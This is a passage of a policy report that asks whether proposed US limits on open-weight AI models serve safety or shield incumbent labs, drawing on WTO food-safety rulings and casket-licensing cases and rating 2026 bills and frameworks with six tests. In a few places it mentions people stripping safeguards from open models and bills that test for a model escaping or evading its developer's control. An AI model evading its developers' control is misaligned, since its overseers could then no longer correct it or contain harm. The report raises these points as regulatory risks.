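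When the European Communities banned beef treated with growth hormones, most studies of these hormones as growth promoters had concluded that they were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but the WTO's Appellate Body called these relevant but not specific enough because they had not examined the residues in treated meat. One scientist estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them from treated meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because the scientist had not studied the residues either.

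The Appellate Body did not demand certainty, however. It said that a risk need not reach any minimum size, that a government could act in good faith on the minority view of qualified scientists, and that the evidence only had to reasonably support the rule. It also held that the panel had been wrong to exclude the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, but the Europeans had not assessed how much harm misuse would do.

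By the same reasoning, a government could restrict open weights because people might remove a model's safeguards, but it would first have to assess the likely harm. A study showing that AI helps hackers would not be enough, just as the general cancer studies were not.

The panel had objected that Europe was inconsistent because it allowed unlimited natural hormones in foods such as eggs and broccoli. The Appellate Body thought this comparison absurd, since limiting natural hormones would require massive interference with nature and ordinary life. But it found no justification for banning the hormones in dispute while allowing carbadox, a piglet feed additive known to cause cancer.

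Such an inconsistency is only a warning sign. The complaining countries also had to show that it led to discrimination or disguised protection, and the Appellate Body decided that they had not, partly because Europeans were genuinely anxious about the hormones. The European Commission welcomed the ruling, which reversed two of the panel's three conclusions, although the ban still failed for lack of a risk assessment.

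#### Salmon

Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon in 1975 to keep foreign fish diseases out of its waters. Canada began WTO proceedings in 1995, according to DFAT's *Australia*, a summary by the Australian foreign ministry. The Appellate Body issued its report, the WTO's *Australia* (1998), in October 1998.

Australia's ban on imported salmon failed on consistency as well as evidence. Australia had not properly assessed how likely each disease was to arrive, or how much other precautions would reduce that likelihood. It also admitted frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. A draft of its risk report recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the final version recommended keeping the ban and did not adequately explain the change. Australia's controls on moving salmon within the country were also less strict. The WTO's Appellate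 Body concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

The WTO's Appellate Body did not have enough facts to decide whether a less restrictive rule than Australia's ban on salmon imports would have worked. Australia adopted one anyway in July 1999. Farmers Weekly's *Australia backs down on salmon imports* reported that chilled and frozen salmon could come in without heads or guts, after washing and inspection. Canada had threatened a 100 percent surtax on A$60 million of Australian goods, so the change does not prove that Australian officials had decided the ban was unnecessary. Salmon growers compared the new rules to letting in foot-and-mouth disease. They had a A$120 million industry to protect from competition, but they also had the most to lose if imports did bring in disease. A later panel rejected most of Canada's objections to the new rules.

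### Licences to sell caskets

American courts have disagreed about how closely to examine rules that protect a trade. Three cases concerned state laws that generally allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets.

Tennessee required casket sellers to hold a funeral director's licence, which took two years of training. A state board ordered Nathaniel Craigmiles and others, who had no licence, to stop selling caskets from their two shops, although they handled no bodies. The state said the requirement protected public health and grieving customers. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit rejected both reasons. Tennesseans could legally bury a relative in a homemade casket or in none, and if leaks were a danger, the state could have set a standard for caskets. Funeral homes typically marked up their caskets by 250 to 600 percent, and there was no evidence that their caskets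 protected better than the shops' cheaper ones. The court concluded that the law's real purpose was to shield funeral directors from competition, which was not a legitimate aim.

The monks of St. Joseph Abbey in Louisiana sold plain wooden caskets for $1,500 and $2,000, well below funeral homes' prices. To do so legally, they would have needed embalming facilities, a parlour for thirty people and a full-time funeral director, although customers could buy caskets online from out-of-state sellers who did not have to meet these requirements. By law, funeral directors and embalmers held eight of the nine seats on the board that ordered the monks to stop. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit accepted that a state may favour an industry if this also serves the public, and may supply its reasons afterwards, but the facts must not contradict those reasons, or the favour is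 "a naked transfer of wealth".

Oklahoma required applicants for a licence to sell caskets to embalm 25 bodies, and less than 5 percent of the required education and training concerned selling caskets. The Tenth Circuit still upheld the law in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). All three judges agreed that courts should not inquire into the legislature's motives. Two also held that a state may protect a local industry for its own sake, and told the sellers to take their complaint to the voters. They feared that a stricter test would endanger other licences and the benefits states offer to attract employers. The third judge, Timothy Tymkovich, thought that a law protecting an industry must also serve some public interest. He found that this one did, because officials had used it against funeral directors who abused customers, which gave the public at least some protection.

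The courts' disagreement remains unresolved. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Oklahoma case in a brief order, *Powers v. Harris* (2005), and it also declined to review the Louisiana case, according to Religion Clause's *Cert. Denied In Monks' Victory Over Restrictive Rules Limiting Sale of Caskets* (2013).

All three courts used a lenient test, under which a law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. An open-weight rule could pass that test and still be a bad one, and legislators can require much more of it. The advice to rely on voters is also weak where the interests of a small trade conflict with those of a scattered public. Bills to open up casket sales died in committee in Oklahoma and Louisiana, although no member of the public opposed the Louisiana bills.

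### Six tests for an open-weight rule

The trade and casket cases suggest checking whether a rule is consistent, what the alternatives are, and what evidence supports it. The histories of AT&T, encryption and AI lobbying suggest also asking who is exempt, what a company has risked by taking its position, and what disinterested experts think.

#### Does the rule follow the risk or the openness?

A capability threshold is tied to risk because it applies to any model that can do something dangerous. Officials can test another kind of rule by comparing an open-weight model with a closed one of similar ability and asking why the rule treats them differently, as the WTO Appellate Body did with growth hormones and carbadox.

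There may be a good reason for a rule to cover open-weight models and ignore closed ones, since people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. But such a rule is much harder to defend if the closed models' safeguards often fail.

Neutral wording can also mislead, because a rule that doesn't mention open weights may still exclude them. For example, only closed developers can comply with a duty to monitor every copy of a model.

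#### Does it bind its backer?

To judge whether a bill serves safety or protects incumbents, officials can examine its exemptions, size limits and starting dates, along with estimates of what compliance would cost each company. AT&T, for example, did not require its protective device for the equipment it leased to customers. If a bill backed by a closed lab similarly exempted the lab's own models, and those models were as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, the lab would have to explain the exemption.

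Some exemptions have good explanations. For example, a law might exempt small developers because their models can do little harm. A rule's backer can profit from it even when bound by it, either because the rule hurts competitors more or because the backer already does what it requires. Officials should therefore compare the costs the rule would add for the backer and for its competitors, including the cost of having to stop publishing weights.

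#### Would a less restrictive rule do as well?

As under the WTO's conditions, someone who proposes an alternative to a safety rule should have to show that it is practical and would prevent as much harm. For open weights, alternatives might include releasing a model in stages, removing dangerous training data or requiring cloud companies to monitor the models they host.

Which alternatives to a rule are acceptable depends on how officials define its goal. If the goal is to keep a developer in control of every copy, only a closed model can meet it. If the goal is to prevent attacks on hospitals, faster software repairs could also help. The WTO agreement also requires an importing country to accept a different safety method if the exporter objectively shows that it gives the same protection. An AI law could likewise let developers use a different method if they show that it protects equally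 well.

An alternative that looks equally good in theory may fail in practice. Monitoring by cloud companies, for instance, would miss criminals who ran a model on their own machines.

#### Did the backer hold this view when it cost money?

Dated statements, letters and votes can show whether a company held its position before it stood to gain from it, or kept it after its interests changed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs' warnings have coincided with growing competition from cheaper Chinese models.

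As open-weight models improve, they become both more dangerous and a greater commercial threat to closed labs. A sincere lab and a self-interested one would probably both push harder for restrictions as this happens, so the timing is only weak evidence of self-interest. A stronger sign would be a lab that opposed a rule while it published weights and demanded the same rule after it stopped, with no new evidence of danger in between.

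Even good evidence of sincerity answers only the question of motive, and a sincere lab can overestimate a danger.

#### Do informed people with no stake agree?

In the Louisiana case, the Federal Trade Commission had already considered whether independent casket sellers needed more regulation and had found no evidence that they caused consumers significant injury. The commission had no financial stake in casket sales, so its finding was more useful than the funeral directors' warnings.

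Disinterested experts on frontier AI are hard to find because many have worked for a lab, received money from one or built a career on open models. Officials can ask experts to disclose these ties and can choose people with opposing interests. In the hormones dispute, the panel consulted the parties about which scientists to appoint, and those appointed included nationals of each party.

Agreement can also mislead if everyone relies on the same study. Experts who haven't examined the particular danger may know little more about it than other people, as the estimate about breast cancer shows.

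#### Does the claim survive independent testing?

Before a test begins, the company making a safety claim should say what result would count against that claim. If it says an open-weight model would let amateurs attack hospitals, testers can compare amateurs who have the model with others who have only the tools already available. The claim would be supported if the first group did much better, and there would be reason to doubt it if the two groups did equally well. The government making the rule doesn't have to run the test itself. The WTO's Appellate Body allows countries to rely on another country's risk assessment, so a small country could use work by Britain's AI Security Institute.

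Tests go out of date quickly, as the jump in hacking ability from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. They may also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. A failed claim does not prove bad faith. The FDA denied most of the petitions drug companies filed against generics, but it accused petitioners of seeking delay far less often.

### Weighing the answers

The tests will often point in different directions. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives officials a way to combine the answers:

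posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that a rule is mainly protective before the official considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the rule is mainly protective, divided by the chance of seeing it if safety justifies the rule. Evidence with a ratio near 1 changes the odds very little.

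Suppose a closed lab supports a bill requiring a licence to publish powerful weights, and the bill either mainly protects incumbents or is justified by safety. This simplification leaves out honest mistakes. An official initially gives a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the bill mainly protects incumbents. All the figures in the table are invented, and each row updates the result of the previous one.

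| Evidence | Chance if protective | Chance if justified | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the bill is protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 25% |
| The backer profits | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 28% |
| The backer's equally dangerous models are exempt | 60% | 5% | 12 | 83% |
| Independent tests confirm the danger | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 58% |

The backer's profit is weak evidence of protection, because companies usually profit from the rules they support, including good ones. The exemption is strong evidence, because a bill designed for safety would seldom exempt an equally dangerous product. If the official had found that the bill covered the backer's models, the probability of protection would have fallen from 28 percent to 14 percent.

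The result depends on the guesses. If 20 percent of justified bills contained such an exemption instead of 5 percent, finding one would raise the probability to 54 percent, not 83 percent. The official should try several plausible figures and distrust a conclusion that changes with small adjustments.

Officials can also easily count the same evidence twice. A company usually profits from an exemption, so an official who has already counted the exemption as evidence learns almost nothing more from the profit. Likewise, three expert opinions based on the same test should count for little more than the test itself.

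### Two ways to be wrong

An official can err by rejecting a rule that the public needs or by adopting one that mainly protects incumbents. The better choice depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do.

Let p be the probability that the rule is protective, H the harm from rejecting a needed rule, and L the loss from adopting a protective one. Adoption has an expected loss of pL, and rejection an expected loss of (1 − p)H. Adoption is therefore better when

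p / (1 − p) < H / L.

Suppose H is 300 and L is 100, so the official should adopt the bill if the odds that it is protective are below 3. The odds are 4.75 after the discovery of the exemption, so the official should reject the bill. The independent tests lower the odds to about 1.36, so the official should then adopt the bill, even though it is still more likely than not to be protective.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a closed lab could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough catastrophe, and a chipmaker could defeat almost any rule by predicting the end of American innovation. Both estimates therefore need evidence. There is usually also a third choice, and here the obvious one is to remove the exemption, which would make the bill less protectionist without reducing safety.

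#### Irreversible losses

Nobody can recall published weights, so an official who wrongly allows a release cannot undo it, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule. This is a reason to delay a release when the model would give attackers a new and serious ability. The reason is much weaker when attackers can already download an equally capable model, foreign or domestic, because those weights cannot be recalled either.

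Lost competition can be hard to recover too. A start-up that closes during a two-year ban may not reopen afterwards, and its engineers may go to work for the incumbents. The incumbents would also have more money to defend the ban. Louisiana's restriction on casket sales was the last of its kind in the country when the monks challenged it, and the legislature still did not repeal it.

A short provisional rule can reduce both dangers. If the tests leave a 58 percent chance that the bill is protectionist, rejecting it has an expected loss of about 127, and adopting it permanently has an expected loss of about 58. If a six-month pause caused a loss of 10 and a further study then reliably gave the right answer, the total expected loss would be 10. Real studies are less reliable, so the advantage would be smaller. The pause should also end automatically unless legislators vote to renew it, because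 otherwise a company that profits from it could keep it in place by blocking a repeal.

### Will lobbyists learn to pass the tests?

Once companies know that officials look for exemptions, a closed lab that wants protection will stop asking for obvious ones. If only 5 percent of protective bills then contained an exemption, the same rate as for justified bills, checking for one would no longer help officials tell the two apart.

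But the lab would have given up its exemption, so the rule would cover its own dangerous models. A lab that accepted a less restrictive alternative to avoid suspicion would leave its competitors with more freedom. In both cases the public gains even if the lab's motives don't change.

Companies can pass the tests of motive and expert opinion without benefiting the public. A lab can endorse a costly bill that it expects to fail, or fund researchers years before it needs their support. Officials should give such evidence less weight as companies learn to produce it. They should also choose the testers and publish every result, because a lab that picks the tester, or the version of its own model used for comparison, can influence the results.

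Writing a rule in neutral terms that burdens only competitors would probably be the hardest tactic to stop. Before a vote, officials can ask independent economists to estimate what the rule would cost each group, then compare those estimates with what companies have spent a year later. If the rule has driven out open-weight developers without preventing the harm it targets, legislators should change it, even if its wording is neutral.

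Opponents of restrictions can also exploit the tests, because they can always suggest a milder rule or ask for another study. AT&T stayed on the committee writing certification standards while it opposed certification in what a jury later found was bad faith. Officials can set a deadline for proposing alternatives and require evidence for each one. A cloud company that says its own monitoring would make a licence unnecessary should have to show how much misuse it can catch.

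## Current proposals put to the tests

At the start of December 2026, American companies could still legally download, use and publish open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The government was reviewing some frontier models before release, under a framework that left open models alone. Congress was considering several stricter bills but had passed none.

### The August framework

The framework followed the Trump administration's June executive order. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies may submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but Axios reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports that American open-weight models are exempt.

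Participation is formally voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A lab considering refusal would remember that the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

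The framework burdens closed labs and spares their open competitors, so it is poor evidence that closed labs have captured the White House. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. But the framework does badly on the test of whether a rule follows the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as a leading closed model from June, yet only closed models go through the review. The framework's text is also secret, so outsiders cannot check its other exemptions.

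Three bills on frontier AI were competing in Congress in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. Senate leaders were negotiating another. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that this bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on who would test the models. A new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

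### Keeping American companies from Chinese models

Officials could act against Chinese models without a new law. The Commerce Department could add more labs to the Entity List, and security agencies could issue a warning. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that officials have also floated banning the models from government systems and declaring a national emergency, which would let them restrict commercial dealings involving the models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September is milder. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

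Officials who favour such measures cite national security and intellectual property. The burden would fall on Chinese labs and their American users, while closed labs and American open-weight developers would gain customers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

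A blacklist depends on the developer's nationality rather than the model's abilities. It would bar a weak Chinese translation model but not a far more capable American model. The American developers who gain from it would give up nothing. Tests by British and American officials support the claim that Chinese models can help hackers, but, as Amodei argued in July, restricting legitimate American businesses would not stop attackers.

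The risk of a backdoor is a better reason to consider nationality, but it supports a procurement ban for defence agencies much more than a blacklist for everyone. An official warning is milder than either, and buyers could judge it for themselves if the agency issuing it published its evidence.

One apparent compromise is to let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability. This rule might push customers towards the largest cloud companies, because Microsoft could afford the liability more easily than a small hosting company could.

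### Measures against distillation

Anthropic and the administration both want action against labs that copy American models by distillation. No single bill sets out the measures, which could range from penalties for fraudulent accounts to a ban on any model that officials believe was made this way. The measures would mainly burden Chinese labs, but a broad rule could also apply to American start-ups that train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

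A rule against distillation would regulate models by how they were trained, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. It would cover a harmless homework tutor that learned from Claude but miss a dangerous model that a lab trained independently. The safety argument for the rule is indirect, since slower copying would mainly give defenders more time. Closed labs would also gain extra months of sales, and they would lose little by supporting the rule because they are usually the ones being copied.

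Just Security argues that using national security powers to protect a company's intellectual property is an abuse of those powers. It recommends that a lab take its complaint to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can bar infringing imports or order sellers to stop. Moonshot denies distilling other companies' models, and a hearing would let it answer the evidence. An order against imports might do little about a file anyone can download, but it could stop American companies from selling access to the model.

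A narrower law could punish people who use false identities to extract a model's outputs on a large scale. Independent investigators could check the account records, which would be much easier than proving how much a finished model had learned from those outputs. Researchers could estimate how much it had learned by training two small models on the same data, adding another model's outputs to only one, and comparing the results.

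### Testing all sufficiently capable models

A proposal in Just Security would require every highly capable model, American or foreign, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Amodei has also called for mandatory tests of open and closed models. Such a rule would apply according to a model's risk and would bind its own backers, so it does well on the first two of this report's tests. Its details could still favour incumbents or require too little of them.

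Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The draft became public in October when Politico obtained a copy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

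Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. After other safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

This draft does not fit the theory that Anthropic's main aim is to suppress open weights. Requiring an imminent risk makes some sense for a hosted model, because officials can still have the model withdrawn when the danger grows. With an open-weight model, their last chance to act comes before publication, when the harm may be months away and so not yet imminent. A company trying to shut out open competitors would probably have made their releases easier to block. The draft looks more like an attempt to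 limit the government's power over Anthropic, which is a reason to suspect corrosive capture, the kind that weakens regulation.

Anyone writing such a law also has to decide what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan for federal rules depends on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist. If a law required models to pass tests before independent scientists had developed good ones, officials might adopt whatever tests the leading labs already used. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry body modelled on the government-supervised one that regulates American stockbrokers. It could draw on the labs' expertise, but it would also give them more influence over the tests their competitors have to pass.

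### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released this 269-page discussion draft in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft's main rules on frontier AI would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. By the time they release a model, these developers would have to publish a report on its uses, risks and safeguards. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened lives. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

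Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, to check whether they were complying and had adequate safeguards. The definition of a large developer mostly follows state laws, which set the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue.

These duties would apply to both open and closed developers, and none requires a developer to monitor or recall copies. The plan must cover the security of the model's weights, and this requirement could become a hidden ban on publication unless regulators make clear that it means preventing theft before release.

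The strongest objection to the draft was to a clause that would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought this clause made it harmful overall. The clause would also have given OpenAI something like the relief from state laws that the company requested in March 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), members of both parties supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

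Bullock also found a gap in the audit requirement. The regulator could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the draft was unclear about what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate. A developer might therefore comply by paying for an audit, even if it ignored the findings.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version does not override stronger state laws and that Obernolte is not formally backing it. The change addresses Bullock's main objection but may have led Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, to withdraw his support.

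### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of this bill in November and a draft text on December 2. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. States could adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

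Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before a release, which is different from a power to block releases. The difference could be small in practice, because a developer that has to wait for government tests and meet government standards needs something close to permission to publish. As with Amodei's proposed tests, the effect on open weights would depend on whether the standards measured dangerous abilities or required permanent control over users.

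Closed labs seeking protection would be unlikely to choose this bill, because it would impose its heaviest demands on the largest American labs, and limits on new abilities would probably help the competitors trying to catch up with them. But American officials cannot easily place evaluators inside a lab in Beijing, so an American open-weight developer might have to wait for approval while Moonshot published its weights.

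Liability could be a greater threat to open weights than the tests. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this liability covered versions that strangers had modified, an open-weight developer would have no way to limit it after release. Suppose 10,000 modified copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $10 million in damage. The developer's expected bill is

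10,000 × 0.0001 × $10 million = $10 million a year,

which a non-profit with a $6 million budget could not pay. Deliberate attacks might not count, since the attacker intended them, but a badly modified agent could still do a lot of unintended damage.

Congress could make whoever modifies a model responsible for the harm that the changes cause, and leave the original developer responsible for faults that were already there. This would be fairer, but it could let a developer publish a model with weak safeguards and blame whoever removes them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Developers usually get this kind of legal protection by meeting conditions, which could include testing how easily users can remove the safeguards.

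Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the government would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model. It could use those powers to stop companies from hosting a dangerous open-weight model, but not to stop people from using private copies.

### How the proposals compare

The table applies the six tests to each proposal. "Unclear" means that the available evidence does not settle the question.

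| Proposal | Follows the risk? | Binds its backers? | Would a milder rule fail? | Did backers accept a cost? | Do disinterested experts agree? | Do tests support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist of Chinese models | No | No | No | Unclear | Divided | Danger yes, remedy no |
| Measures against distillation | Indirectly | Barely | Probably not | No | Divided | Partly |
| Testing all capable models | Yes | Yes | Depends on the penalty for failing | Partly | Many support it | Yes for hacking, less for biology |
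| Great American AI Act draft | Mostly | Yes, but with relief from state laws | Mostly | Unclear | Some, with changes | Audits not yet tried |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Mostly | Yes | Unclear, especially for liability | Unclear | Too early to know | Depends on the standards |

A blacklist is easier to defend on motive than on effect. A security official who fears Chinese backdoors has no product to protect, and Anthropic has publicly rejected a ban that would have helped it commercially. But a blacklist would heavily burden American users while barely hindering attackers. The SAFE AI Act could have a similar problem if sponsors with no commercial motive made open-weight developers liable for every modified copy.

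Anthropic would profit from a narrow law against fraudulent distillation and might support it for that reason alone, but officials could still justify the law as a measure against fraud. Mandatory testing could also be worth adopting even if every lab that supported it wanted to burden its rivals, provided the tests measured real dangers and applied to the supporting labs too.

### Drafting rules so that motive matters less

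Legislators can write a rule that works reasonably well even if some of its backers want protection from competition. The choices below all help, but each has a weakness that companies or officials could exploit.

#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold covers open and closed models alike, but officials have to test a model to know whether it crosses the threshold, so laws often use computing power as a substitute. A common estimate of training computation is

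6 × parameters × fragments of training text.

By this estimate, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion fragments of text would take about 4.2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/2,400 of the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft. If its developer trained it on specialised data about viruses, it could be more dangerous in biology than a general model above the threshold. Distillation makes this problem worse because it needs less computation.

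The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would not have solved this. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the regulator could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. Raising them would exempt more developers but would never bring a dangerous small model under the rules. Congress could let the regulator cover a particular model below the thresholds if independent tests showed a serious danger. Incumbents might then lobby the regulator to cover their competitors' models, so the developer should be able to see the evidence and appeal.

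#### Exemptions for small developers

A revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but revenue measures a company's ability to pay, and a group that earns nothing can still publish a dangerous model. A spending threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would cover a wealthy lab that gives its models away. Neither threshold would cover someone who spent little money modifying another developer's weights. For models with a plausible route to serious harm, free public testing would be safer than an exemption.

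#### Independent test bodies

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits in which the audited company pays the auditor. Bullock expects these auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the results, but a lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. The government could instead collect a fee from developers and assign the auditors itself.

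Even then, the regulator's budget would depend on the companies it regulates, so it might hesitate to do anything that shrank them. Taxpayers could fund the tests instead. The draft Great American AI Act would do this by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, but a hostile Congress could cut the money. Staffing is harder, because a ban on hiring people who had worked for a leading lab would leave the agency short of expertise. Waiting periods and mixed teams would reduce bias but not eliminate it.

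#### Published results

If officials publish test results, outsiders can check whether the officials treat open and closed models alike. The current framework does not make this possible. But publishing everything could teach someone to repeat an attack that a model helped plan, and developers could tune their models to pass a test whose questions they had seen. Officials could publish the scores and general methods and give the details only to vetted reviewers, including some chosen by open-weight developers.

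#### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes a rule's supporters show that it still works. But a useful rule can lapse because legislators are busy or a small group blocks renewal. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire, and the Great American AI Act draft had to include a clause to save it. Companies might also delay spending on safety if they expected a rule to disappear. If an independent body had to publish a review well before the expiry date, legislators would have less excuse for letting a good rule lapse or renewing a bad one.

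#### Disclosure of contacts

The public learned what Anthropic's draft bill contained only after Politico obtained it. A law could require officials and legislators to disclose their meetings with companies and publish any bill text they receive. Researchers could then trace a suspicious exemption to whoever proposed it. Companies would probably respond by working more through trade associations and think tanks, so the law would have to cover groups that companies fund. Disclosure could discourage a lab from warning officials frankly about a weakness in its own model, which is a good reason to allow security information to be published later.

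### The antitrust exemption

Leading labs also want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, customers or how much to sell, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like such an agreement. The labs have a reasonable argument. Two labs might both prefer to spend another month on tests, but neither will wait if the other is likely to release first. An agreement to wait could make both labs and the public safer.

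The pause would also give each lab another month to sell its existing models without new competition from the other. If closed labs paused for three months and Moonshot kept working, the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost disappear. The labs would then have a stronger commercial reason to ask for restrictions on open weights, and could present them as necessary to make the pause work.

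Sharing information threatens competition much less than agreeing on release dates does. The 2015 cybersecurity law already lets companies share information about threats without antitrust concerns, and the Great American AI Act draft would extend it to 2035, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Congress could write a similar exemption for safety test methods, serious incidents and ways users have defeated safeguards. The exemption should be open to developers of open-weight models, who would otherwise learn about common dangers later than their closed competitors.

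Agreements between labs to delay releases or refuse service to suspected distillers need closer control, because they could raise prices or shut out an innocent company. Labs can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, so those seeking an antitrust exemption should have to explain why that is not enough. If Congress still thought an exemption necessary, it could require officials to approve each agreement for a limited time and publish the terms. A law that set the same testing period for every sufficiently capable model would make many of these agreements unnecessary, because labs would no longer need their competitors to promise to wait.
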